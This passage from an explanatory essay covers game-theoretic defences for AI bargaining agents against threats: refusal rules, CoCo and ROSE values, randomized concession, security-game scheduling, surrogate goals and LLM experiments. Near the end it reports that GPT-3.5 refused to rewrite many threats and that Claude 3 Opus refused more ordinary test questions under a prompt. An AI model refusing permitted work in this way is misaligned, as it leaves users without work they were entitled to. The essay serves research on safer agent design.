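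A third group profits from a reputation for carrying out threats. A threatener who loses 2 by doing the harm, but frightens one more target into handing over 6, gains 4 overall. The essay gives the mafia as an example, but says that in most cases a bad reputation probably hurts the threatener because others become less willing to cooperate. A refusal rule does little against this group, but punishment or keeping the attack out of the news might do more.

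### Defining a threat in code

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent can recognize a threat. It can't do this from the payoffs alone, because extortion can have the same payoffs as ordinary bargaining. Suppose workers want a raise that would cost their company 6, and a strike would cost the workers 2 and the company 10. These numbers are the same as in the running example.

The code needs a baseline, an account of what would have happened by default. Each of the three tests below uses a different baseline, and a "yes" means that the demand is a threat.

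- **Yesterday:** Would refusing leave the agent worse off than it was before the demand?
- **Self-interest:** Once the agent has refused, would the other side do better by backing down?
- **No reply:** Would refusing leave the agent worse off than if the other side had known from the start that the agent couldn't respond?

They classify the strike and two other cases. In the lawsuit, a buyer owes a supplier 100, and the supplier would certainly win in court at a cost of 30. In the price rise, a supplier whose parts cost 90 to make raises the price from 100 to 130. It has no contract to deliver more parts, and nobody else wants them.

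| Test | Strike | Lawsuit | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Self-interest | Threat | Not a threat | Threat |
| No reply | Threat | Not a threat | Not a threat |

The yesterday test classifies any unwelcome change as a threat. Under the self-interest test, the lawsuit is not a threat, because the supplier gains 70 by suing. But that test does classify the price rise as a threat, because the supplier would still make 10 by selling at the old price. It does the same for any price above 90 that the seller refuses to lower.

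The no-reply test doesn't classify the price rise as a threat, because a buyer who couldn't respond couldn't order parts either. If the supplier had a contract to deliver at 100 and threatened to break it, the test would correctly classify that as a threat. The no-reply test is also harder to evade than the self-interest test. Suppose a threatener puts up a deposit of 3 that it will lose if it backs down. If the target refuses, the threatener prefers to do the harm, which costs it only 2, so it passes the self-interest test. But it wouldn't have put up the deposit if the target couldn't respond, so it still fails the no-reply test.

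Even this test gives some bad answers. If the buyer owes only 20, suing costs the supplier more than it recovers, so the supplier would not sue a buyer who couldn't respond. The test therefore labels the lawsuit a threat, and the agent refuses to pay a debt it owes. A swindler's lawsuit with a 10% chance of winning 100 gets the same label. To tell the two lawsuits apart, the agent would have to know whether it owes the money.

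Strikes raise a similar problem, since many societies protect the right to strike. A reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda commented that the legal system is a set of collective threats that help people behave better. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. For a complete egoist, such a law is technically extortion, but most people are better off with it. The essay suggests that this benefit may be what separates legitimate pressure from extortion. An agent can hardly calculate the social value of strikes during a negotiation, but its designer can list exceptions, such as court orders, fines and lawful strikes.

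If the agent can read the other side's program, it can try to apply the no-reply test directly by running the program against a simulated stand-in that never responds. But a program that detects the stand-in can attack it without losing anything, which makes the harm look like the program's default behaviour.

### The CoCo and ROSE values

Instead of classifying demands, an agent could calculate how much each side should get and refuse to concede more. The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive value", does this for games in which the players can pay each other. For two players, it has two steps:

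1. Find the highest total payoff the players could reach together, and give each of them half.
2. Imagine a contest in which each player tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. The loser pays the winner half of the winning margin.

*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes the same contest between coalitions in larger games. In the running example, the highest total payoff is 0, when nobody does harm. In the contest, the threatener does the harm and gets −2 while the target gets −10, a margin of 8. The target therefore pays half the margin, which is 4. If the threatener could do 100 of harm while still losing only 2, the margin would be 98 and the target would pay 49. Under the CoCo value, the threatener gains by acquiring a more harmful weapon, even though nobody uses it.

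The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, proposed on the forum LessWrong in 2022, is an attempt to remove this reward. A coin toss decides who goes first. The first player chooses an action and can pay the second to cooperate, but must leave the second with at least what the second could get by looking after itself. The second player keeps any further gain the two can make together. The ROSE value is each player's average payoff over the two orders.

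In the running example, doing the harm only costs the threatener 2, so it does nothing in either order and the target pays nothing. This table shows what the target pays in several versions:

| What the other player can do | CoCo | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| Do 10 of harm at a cost of 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Do 100 of harm at a cost of 2 | 49 | 0 |
| Gain 2 from something that does 10 of harm | 6 | 2 |
| Install a device that does 10 of harm, at a cost of 2, unless the target pays | 4 | 5 |

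The third row could be a factory that saves 2 by dumping waste on its neighbour. Under ROSE, the neighbour pays the factory just enough to make up for the lost saving.

The last row shows a serious weakness in ROSE. If the threatener goes first, it installs the device and demands 10, and the target can do no better than −10. If the target goes first, it commits to paying nothing, and the threatener does no harm. The average payment across the two orders is 5, more than under the CoCo value. ROSE resists harm that doesn't depend on what the target does, but a binding threat is conditional by definition. The proposer acknowledged that threateners still gain from conditional threats, and later reported a variant that avoids the problem but needs more work.

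### Rules that are too broad or too narrow

If a rule for refusing threats is too broad, the agent that follows it becomes hard to trade with. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf that a customer values at 4 and nobody else wants. The baker gains nothing by throwing it away, so a customer who follows the ROSE value offers nothing, or perhaps one cent. If the ingredients cost 1, the baker loses money and stops baking. The customer has treated "pay or I'll bin it" as an empty threat, although the price was meant to cover the baker's costs. The same calculation made before baking gives a price of 1, which at least pays for the ingredients.

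An agent can lose more by mistaking ordinary demands for threats than by giving in to every threat. Suppose an agent receives 200 ordinary demands in addition to its 100 threats, and accepting each ordinary demand would leave it 20 better off. If it mistakes 20% of them for threats and refuses, it loses 40 × 20 = 800, more than the 600 it would lose by giving in to every threat at the fixed demand of 6. Some of the agents it refuses may also see this as bullying and retaliate.

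If a rule for refusing threats covers too little, threateners who can read it can get around it. If the code looks for sentences like "pay or I will harm you", a threatener can sell protection instead. If it uses the yesterday test, the threatener can start the harm first. Suppose the threatener does 1 unit of harm a day for up to ten days, loses 0.2 units a day by doing so, and on the second day offers to stop for a payment of 6. The agent was already being harmed the day before, so the test treats this as an offer. Accepting spares the agent nine more days of harm, so it pays. The no-reply test would catch this, because the threatener would not have started harming a target that couldn't pay.

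The designer can limit outright refusal to demands that clearly fail the no-reply test and are not on the list of exceptions. When a demand is doubtful, the agent could give in only some of the time, often enough to save many honest deals but too rarely to make threats profitable.

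## Making the agent's response random

An agent that gives in only some of the time can publish how often it does so and still be unpredictable in any particular case. Most of the theory behind this comes from Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a random schedule for its guards and an attacker studies the schedule before choosing a target.

### One guard and two sites

A defender has one guard to protect two sites, worth 10 and 5 to an attacker. An attack succeeds only if the guard is at the other site, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. If the guard always stays at the first site, the attacker hits the second and the defender loses 5.

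The defender can do better by sending the guard to the first site with probability 2/3 and to the second site otherwise. An attack then succeeds a third of the time at the first site and two thirds of the time at the second, and gains 3.33 on average at either. Any other probability raises the attacker's average gain at one of the sites. If the guard goes to the first site 80% of the time, attacking the second gains 4 on average, and if the guard goes there 50% of the time, attacking the first gains 5.

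The defender can announce the probability, because the attacker gains 3.33 whether or not it knows the number. But the guard's location on any given day has to stay secret. An attacker that sees it goes to the other site and gains 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 10 = 6.67 on average, which makes the random policy worse than leaving the guard at the first site. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) emphasises that committing to a set of probabilities differs from picking a fixed plan at random and committing to that, because in the second case an observer would know which plan was picked.

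Suppose the attacker sees the guard's location with probability *q*. Under the 2/3 policy, the defender loses 3.33 + 3.33*q*, which reaches 5 when *q* is 50%. The 2/3 policy is still best when *q* is lower than that, but when *q* is higher, the defender should keep the guard at the first site permanently.

### Calculating the best probabilities

A leader can't try every possible set of probabilities one by one, as it could with a short list of definite commitments. In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to find the best set in a two-player game by solving one small problem for each action open to the follower. For a follower action *j*, the leader chooses the probabilities *x*<sub>i</sub> of its own actions to

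maximise Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> *L*(*i*, *j*)

subject to Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> *F*(*i*, *j*) ≥ Σ *x*<sub>i</sub> *F*(*i*, *k*) for every other follower action *k*

where *L* and *F* are the leader's and follower's payoffs, and the probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. The condition makes *j* a best reply. Everything in the problem is linear, so a computer can solve it quickly even for large games. The leader does this for each *j* and keeps the best result.

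In the two-site example, an attack on the first site is a best reply only if the guard is there at most 2/3 of the time, and an attack on the second only if the guard is at the first site at least 2/3 of the time. The solution to both problems is to guard the first site 2/3 of the time, with a loss of 3.33.

The two sides' interests there are directly opposed, so the defender gains nothing by announcing its probabilities. The next game is different:

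| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Top, which is always better for it, the follower plays Left, and the leader gets 2. By committing to Bottom, the leader gets the follower to play Right and earns 3. By committing to play each action half the time, it makes the follower indifferent. If the follower then plays Right, the leader earns 3.5. (The leader can make sure of Right by playing Top slightly less than half the time.)

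Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that, in every finite two-player game, a leader who can commit to probabilities gets equilibrium payoffs at least as high as if both players moved at once. Because a game can have several equilibria, the result compares the whole set of payoffs in each case. It assumes that the follower sees the leader's probabilities and always picks a best reply. Committing to a single action carries no such guarantee. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a leader who had to commit to one move would always lose.

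The calculation becomes NP-hard if the follower could be any of several types. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends the calculation to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome, and gives efficient methods for some of these games but not for others.

### Los Angeles airport and the port of Boston

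In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in its eight terminals. Until then, they had set up one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated the locations in a fixed order that anyone could learn by watching. ARMOR calculates the best probabilities against several types of attacker and draws a random schedule from them. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes an interface that lets the police override the schedule, though they have not done so.

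The evidence on how well ARMOR works comes from *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). In ARMOR's own model of the airport, three dog teams following its schedule did better than six teams choosing terminals completely at random. This comparison assumes that real attackers value the targets as the model does. The researchers also had people play a game about stealing pirates' treasure, in which some players saw nothing of the defence and others saw it perfectly. ARMOR's schedules beat completely random ones in every version of the game.

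Records from the airport are harder to interpret. In January 2009, seven stops turned up firearms and the police made five arrests. But there is no comparable month without ARMOR, and a larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure deterrence, because that would mean counting attacks that did not happen. Similarly, a designer looking at an agent's record of threats cannot count the threats that were never made.

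The US Coast Guard has used a similar program, PROTECT, to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. Before that, patrols had peaked on one day of the week and dropped on another. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012), PROTECT eliminated these patterns and increased patrols around the most valuable targets. A team of Coast Guard staff playing terrorists judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illegal activity than before, but they had received better patrol guidance at the same time.

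Both programs made schedules harder to predict, but no one knows how many attacks this prevented. They also show that a defender can be open about using randomness. ARMOR received national press coverage, and Taylor and colleagues argue that this doesn't make it less effective, because its calculations assume that attackers have studied the policy.

### Attackers who see part of the draw

An attacker may see only part of what the defender is doing. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with two guards and four targets. If the attacker picks target 1 or 2, the defender gains 1 if that target is guarded and loses 2 if it is not. If the attacker picks target 3 or 4, the defender gains 2 if it is guarded and loses 1 if it is not. The game is zero-sum, and the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard.

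| Defender's policy | Defender's payoff without the leak | With the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 two thirds of the time, otherwise 3 and 4 | 0 | −1.33 |
| Guard each target equally often as above, but use all six pairs | 0 | −0.89 |
| Always guard 1, plus 2 (5/9 of the time), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Under the policy in the top row, an attacker that sees a guard at target 1 can infer that the other guard is at target 2, so it attacks 3 or 4. Using all six pairs reduces what the attacker learns from seeing a guard at target 1. Xu and colleagues proved that the policy in the bottom row is the best one against this leak. That policy fixes whether the target the attacker can see is guarded, so the attacker learns nothing by looking, and randomizes which of the other targets are guarded.

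Finding the best policy is much harder when information can leak from many targets. Xu and colleagues proved that a key step in the usual method becomes NP-hard, though it stays manageable if only a few targets can leak. *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (2017) proposes choosing the most random schedule that still gives each target its intended amount of protection.

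Software can have the same weakness. If a purchasing agent uses one random number to decide both whether to accept a late delivery and whether to pay a higher price, a supplier who learns the first decision can predict the second.

### Attackers who misjudge the probabilities

In the two-site example, an attacker who misjudges the guard's habits can't hurt the defender, because both sites give the attacker 3.33. Mistakes matter more when the leader relies on a particular reply. In the game with Top and Bottom, a follower who slightly overestimates how often the leader plays Top will switch to Left, and the leader's payoff falls from 3.5 to 1.5. If the leader plays Top 45% of the time instead of 50%, it gives up only 0.05 and can tolerate overestimates of up to five percentage points.

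The defender may not know whether the attacker has seen its policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* identifies a large class of games in which the defender doesn't need to know, because the best policy to announce is also an equilibrium policy when nothing is announced. This holds when the attacker can strike only one target and a guard who can cover a group of targets could also cover any part of that group. It can fail when the attacker can strike several targets at once.

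PROTECT assumes that attackers make mistakes. In its model, an attacker is more likely to choose a better target but sometimes chooses a worse one. In simulations where crews didn't follow the schedule exactly, planning for such an attacker worked better than planning for a perfect one.

A leader can also be deliberately vague. *The Value of Ambiguous Commitments in Multi-Follower Games* (Collina, Derr and Roth, 2024) studies leaders who announce a set of possible policies to followers who prepare for the worst one. This vagueness can help against a single follower who must pick one definite action, but not against one who can choose at random.

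### Attackers who fake their preferences

A defender often has to learn what an attacker wants by watching it, and the attacker can exploit this. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B. Type A gains 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2. Type B gains 1 from a successful attack on either. Both types lose 1 if the ranger is patrolling the area they attack. The ranger loses 1 if the attack succeeds, and gains 1 for stopping it in area 1 or 0.99 for stopping it in area 2.

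A ranger who knows the type should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B. The ranger averages 0.5 against A and 0 against B, and neither poacher gains anything. But a type A poacher can behave exactly like type B. The ranger then patrols area 1 only half the time, and the poacher attacks there and gains 1 on average. The ranger's average across both types falls from 0.25 to 0.

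The ranger can prevent this by changing its policy for type B to patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B will then attack area 2. A type A poacher could keep pretending to be type B only by attacking area 2 as well, which would lose it about 1/3 on average, so it stops pretending. The change lowers the ranger's payoff against type B by 0.005 but restores its overall average to 0.2475.

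In other games, a leader that ignores this kind of deception can lose nearly everything. Gan and colleagues also proved that finding a policy even close to the best one is hard in general. The follower's task is easier. In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved that a follower who can fake any preferences can quickly calculate which ones to fake. The follower can then get essentially its favourite outcome among those that give the leader at least what the leader could guarantee itself.

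### Giving in to threats some of the time

A single guard can't protect two sites at once, and an attacker gains by robbing the unguarded one, so the defender has to accept some loss. A threatener, by contrast, loses by carrying out a threat, so an agent that always refuses already loses nothing to threateners who read its policy and can still back down. Giving in some of the time can help only with the remaining demands, which come from threateners who act regardless or from honest agents whose demands look like threats. The results from airports and harbours are little evidence of how well this works.

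Let *x* be the demand, *c* the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, and *p* the probability that the agent gives in. The threatener expects *px* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is negative if

*p* < *c*/(*x* + *c*)

With a demand of 6 and a cost of 2, the limit is 2/8, which is the 25% found earlier. This table gives the limit for other demands, with a threatened harm of 10:

| Demand | The agent must give in less often than | Average loss at that limit if the threatener acts regardless |
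|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.00 |
| 6 | 25% | 9.00 |
| 9 | 18.2% | 9.82 |

An agent that always refuses would lose 10 in every row. Giving in some of the time therefore saves a lot when the demand is small and very little when it is large. The saving is greatest when the threatener would lose far more by carrying out the threat than it is demanding. In Mechanical Blackmail, publishing the information would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 and she demands $1,000, so the limit is about 99.9%. If someone threatened it anyway, an agent that paid just under 99.9% of the time would lose about $2,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. This works only if the blackmailer can predict the agent's probability of paying but not its actual choice.

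The agent should use a different probability for each demand. If it gave in 24% of the time whatever the demand, a threatener could demand 9 and expect 0.24 × 9 − 0.76 × 2 = 0.64.

The rule can also save some honest deals. In the previous section's example, an agent lost 800 by refusing 40 ordinary demands that it mistook for threats. If it accepted 24% of such doubtful demands, it would recover 192 on average. A real threat that demanded 6 and cost 2 to carry out would still be unprofitable on average.

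### Estimating the threatener's cost

The formula relies on the agent's estimate of *c*, and a threatener has a reason to exaggerate its cost. If it convinces the agent that carrying out the threat would cost 10 when it would really cost 2, the limit for a demand of 6 rises to 62.5%. If the agent gives in that often, the threatener's expected gain is 0.625 × 6 − 0.375 × 2 = 3.

A threatener can also lose less than expected by carrying out a threat, because some threateners gain a useful reputation by doing so. If that reputation is worth 1 to the threatener, its net loss is 1, and the limit on the agent's probability of giving in falls to 14.3%. If the reputation is worth 2 or more, the agent can't safely give in at all.

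A threatener could also reduce its cost by making the threat itself random, committing to do the harm only 61% of the time after a refusal. The target then expects to lose 6.1 by refusing, so a target that picks its best reply still pays 6. But a refusal now costs the threatener only 1.22 on average, so it would earn about 0.5 on average from an agent that gives in 24% of the time. The agent should therefore base *c* on the threatener's average cost under the commitment the threatener actually made.

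Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends refusing to give in when the agent knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. A commenter objected that this encourages threateners to make themselves look like a falling boulder, which people sensibly avoid without considering its payoffs. Others replied that the agent should consider who sent the boulder and what they stand to gain. This is a reasonable rule for something like self-spreading malware, whose owner benefits even though the program can't negotiate.

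The agent also needs a safety margin, because other targets may be more likely to give in. A threatener loses 0.4 on average when it threatens an agent that gives in 20% of the time. But if it can't tell its targets apart, it still makes a profit overall when more than one in 16 of them always gives in. If the agent gives in 24% of the time, about one in 76 is enough.

### Accepting unfair splits

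The same idea applies to bargaining over a gain. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also gets less than it would from a fair one. The example is a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated four times, in which full cooperation gives each player 12 and constant defection gives each 8. An agent that considers 12 each fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and its opponent 14. It can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, because the opponent gains nothing from its different idea of fairness.

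The 2013 post did not use probabilities. Yudkowsky, in *Ultimatum Game*, later turned the principle into the rule that came up in the discussion of commitment races. If an even split of 10 is fair and the proposer keeps 6, the other player accepts with a probability just under 5/6. For an offer of *q* below 5, the page suggests a probability of (5/(10 − *q*))<sup>1.01</sup>. The exponent makes the proposer do slightly worse the less it offers. The table compares this rule with how often people accepted each offer in one experiment:

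| Offer out of 10 | Rule accepts | Proposer's average | People accepted | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 5.00 | 96% | 4.80 |
| 4 | 83% | 4.99 | 79% | 4.74 |
| 3 | 71% | 4.98 | 45% | 3.15 |
| 2 | 62% | 4.98 | 27% | 2.16 |
| 1 | 55% | 4.97 | 20% | 1.80 |

People punished low offers much more harshly than they needed to. Participants who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were more lenient toward offers of 4, accepting them in 92% of cases. A proposer could exploit this, because offering 4 would bring it 5.52 on average, more than it would get by offering 5.

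An agent could reject every offer below 5, but then it would never reach a deal with someone who honestly believed that 4.99 was fair. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later version of Yudkowsky's rule, which also advises against punishing harder because a low offer might be an honest mistake. One of Samin's commenters suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the proposer's best offer, but the agent would accept an offer of 4 only 40% of the time.

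Yudkowsky's rule and the formula for threats are versions of the same condition. If the other side should fairly get *f*, would get *x* if the agent gave in, and would lose *c* if it refused, the agent should give in with a probability below

(*f* + *c*)/(*x* + *c*)

For the unfair split, *f* is 5, *x* is 6 and *c* is 0, so the limit is 5/6. For a threat, *f* is 0, because the threatener should get nothing. In Hutter's version of Chicken, where both drivers get 30 by swerving, *f* is 30, *x* is 40 and *c* is 30, so the limit is 6/7. If an agent swerved 85% of the time against an opponent committed to going straight, the opponent would get 29.5 on average, slightly less than the 30 it would have got by swerving too.

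### Repeated demands

These calculations assume a single demand. If the threatener can repeat a demand of 6 before doing any harm, and the agent makes a new random choice each time, an agent with a 24% chance of giving in to each demand has about a 75% chance of giving in within five attempts. The threatener's expected payoff is then about 4.

The agent could make one random choice and keep to it for the whole dispute. This stops a threatener from gaining by repeating the same demand, but a proposer can still gain by making a series of better offers. The proposer could start by offering 1 out of 10 and raise the offer by 1 after each refusal. If a single random number decides which offers the agent will accept, the proposer gets about 7.7 on average instead of 5.

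In the comments on Samin's essay, the reader who raised this problem suggested refusing every unfair offer after the first refusal. Someone replied that a proposer could then offer 1, which the agent accepts about half the time, and offer 5 if the agent refuses, earning the proposer about 7 on average and the agent about 3. They recommended rejecting the first offer, explaining the policy, and then refusing all further offers, even fair ones, after a random refusal. The reader objected that this would also rule out honest second attempts, such as an improved offer from a supplier whose other buyer has dropped out. Nobody in the discussion found a rule that allows honest second attempts without also rewarding people who pretend to have new information.

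### Keeping the draw secret

The other side must be able to check the probabilities without learning the draw. The designer can publish the rule and have the agent use a standard procedure for tossing a coin at a distance:

1. The agent picks a long random number and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of it, which fixes the number without revealing it.
2. The other side sends its demand together with a random number of its own.
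3. The agent combines the two numbers, and the result decides whether it gives in.
4. The agent reveals its number, so that the other side can check the fingerprint and repeat the calculation.

Neither side can steer the result, as long as the agent's number stays secret until the demand arrives. The agent needs a new number for each dispute, and the number should come from outside the model so that nobody can predict it by running a copy. The agent must also be unable to ignore the result, because an agent that picks its best reply would pay even after drawing a refusal.

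A leak does more damage here than in the two-site example, where the random policy was still best if the attacker saw the guard's location less than half the time. If an agent gives in 24% of the time and a threatener can see the draw, the threatener makes a threat only when the agent will pay. It gains 1.44 per opportunity on average and never has to do the harm. An agent that always refused would lose nothing to this threatener.

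This conclusion still holds if a share *s* of threateners acts regardless. Suppose the rest can see the draw and every threatener demands 6. On average, the agent loses 6 if it always pays and 10*s* if it always refuses. If it gives in 24% of the time, it loses 0.24 × 6 + 0.76 × 10*s*, which lies between the two, so one of the fixed policies is always at least as good.

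## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

An agent that refuses a threat still suffers the full harm if the threatener follows through. A surrogate goal is meant to remove that harm. The designer gives the agent an extra goal that its principal (the person or company it acts for) doesn't share, and has the agent respond to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats of real harm. For example, the agent might treat a rival burning $100 of its own money as just as bad as the rival spending $100 on adverts that attack the principal's business. The rival can then threaten to burn money instead. If the agent refuses and the rival follows through, the principal loses nothing.

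Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*.

### The running example with a surrogate

In the running example, the threatener demands 6 and can inflict 10 of harm on the agent at a cost of 2 to itself. Suppose the agent gives in 70% of the time. The designer now makes the agent count it as a loss of 10 if the threatener burns 2 of its own money.

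| Outcome | Threatener | Agent's own count | Principal, if the threat is real harm | Principal, if the threat is burning money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Agent refuses, threatener follows through | −2 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 3.6 | −7.2 | −7.2 | −4.2 |

The threatener expects 3.6 either way, so it has no reason to make more threats or larger demands. The principal's average loss falls by 3 because the 30% of threats that the agent refuses no longer harm the principal.

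The principal still loses 4.2 in payments. Baumann acknowledges in the post that a surrogate goal doesn't stop extortionists from collecting money or using it to become more powerful, and suggests combining surrogate goals with other defences.

A surrogate goal can redirect only harm that a threatener does to pressure the target. It doesn't help against a sandwich attacker or a thief, who wants the victim's money itself.

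### Setting the price of the surrogate

If burning money leaves the threatener exactly as badly off as doing real harm, it has no reason to prefer the surrogate. The designer can give it a reason by slightly reducing the amount it has to burn. If that amount is only 1.9, the threatener's expected payoff is 3.63 instead of 3.6.

A large discount would attract new threats. If carrying out a threat costs 2, a threatener loses 0.4 on average by threatening an agent that gives in 20% of the time. If the threatener only had to burn 1, it would gain 0.4 on average.

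The designer may also misjudge how much the threatener loses by doing real harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this kind of private information as one of two main obstacles. Suppose a hacker already holds the principal's files and would lose 0.5 by publishing them. Threatening to publish is then worth 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 4.05, so the hacker won't switch to burning 1.9.

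### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. To recognise one, the parties normally have to agree on what would have happened without it, but in bargaining disputes they often disagree about this. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

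Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer gave the idea a formal definition in 2022. Call the original game *G* and the changed game *G*′. An outcome correspondence Φ lists, for each outcome *a* of *G*, the outcomes of *G*′ that could occur in its place. As *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) sets out the condition, *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if some valid Φ satisfies

*u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*′) ≥ *u*<sub>i</sub>(*a*) for every player *i*, every outcome *a* and every *a*′ in Φ(*a*)

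where *u*<sub>i</sub> is player *i*'s real payoff. In at least one possible case, somebody must be certain to do strictly better.

Two assumptions make it possible to find Φ without predicting how anyone will play. The first is that players never choose an action that is worse than some other action no matter what the other players do, so such actions can be removed from the games. The second is that players play the remaining games the same way if those games are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

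In the running example, the surrogate changes neither the threatener's payoffs nor the agent's payoffs as the agent counts them, so both sides should behave as before. Only the principal's real payoff changes, rising from −10 to 0 when the agent refuses. The condition therefore holds, provided the threatener switches to the surrogate.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example in which both players commit in advance. They play Chicken, but player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so nobody expects a concession. The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and to let the papers decide what they really do:

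| Written choices (player 1, player 2) | Payoffs in ordinary play | What they do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Crash 5 times in 12, otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 4 | 4, 4 |

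Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the written game has the same structure as Chicken. Both players can accept the agreement even if each is sure the other would have swerved.

Such agreements don't always exist. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, no agreement can improve on 5, 1 or on 1, 5 for both players, so both outcomes must stay as they are. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves every payoff unchanged, so each player still loses 9 in a crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem by letting the players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write down. With that option, a safe Pareto improvement exists in nearly every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

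### Experiments with language models

Oesterheld, Maxime Riché and colleagues published the first experiments on surrogate goals in April 2026, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spend money on spreading rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount. Each scenario also has a version in which the threatener would spend the money on something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas.

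The aim was for a model to give in to each surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one, without changing in any other way. The researchers compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one
- fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of the desired answers
- a three-step scaffold, in which a program calls the model in three separate conversations
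- the same scaffold with a model fine-tuned for the second step

In the scaffold, the first model call checks for a surrogate threat, in which someone threatens to burn their own money. The second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third responds to the rewritten version without access to the original. If the model could tell that it was responding to a surrogate threat, it might reason that refusing couldn't really hurt its user, and refuse more often.

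The researchers did all the fine-tuning on GPT-3.5 in April 2024. For the second method, they trained the model on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to test whether fine-tuning had made the models protect banknotes in these cases too.

| Method | Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Typical change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
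|---|---|---|
| Prompt, answering immediately | Poor | More than 10 percentage points |
| Prompt, reasoning first | Poor | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | Best | About 9 points |
| Three-step scaffold | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The match score is the average squared difference between two probabilities of giving in, so a score of 0.001 would mean a typical gap of about 3 percentage points. A correction for chance can push the estimates below zero. The scores for changes in how models responded to ordinary threats were below zero for fine-tuning and the scaffold, so neither method had a detectable effect on those responses, but the simple prompt did change them.

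The scaffold worked better than the prompt, both with and without the fine-tuned translator. It worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable answers. GPT-3.5's own answers were better fine-tuning data than those from the more capable GPT-4.

The prompt also had side effects on standard tests. Claude 3 Opus scored much lower on tests of ability, mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's ability scores held up, but the model refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with various statements. The scaffold and fine-tuning had little or no effect on ability scores.

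These are good results for such simple methods, but the experiments tested only the target's side. No threatener had to choose between threatening real harm and threatening the surrogate, or decide whether to believe the agent. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real company might respond to an attack with its own adverts, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. Some models were inclined to refuse every threat, so the researchers had to write instructions that made them give in sometimes. All the models are at least two years old. A designer could run a more direct test by measuring how much another agent can extract with each kind of threat.

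### Threateners who doubt or ignore the surrogate

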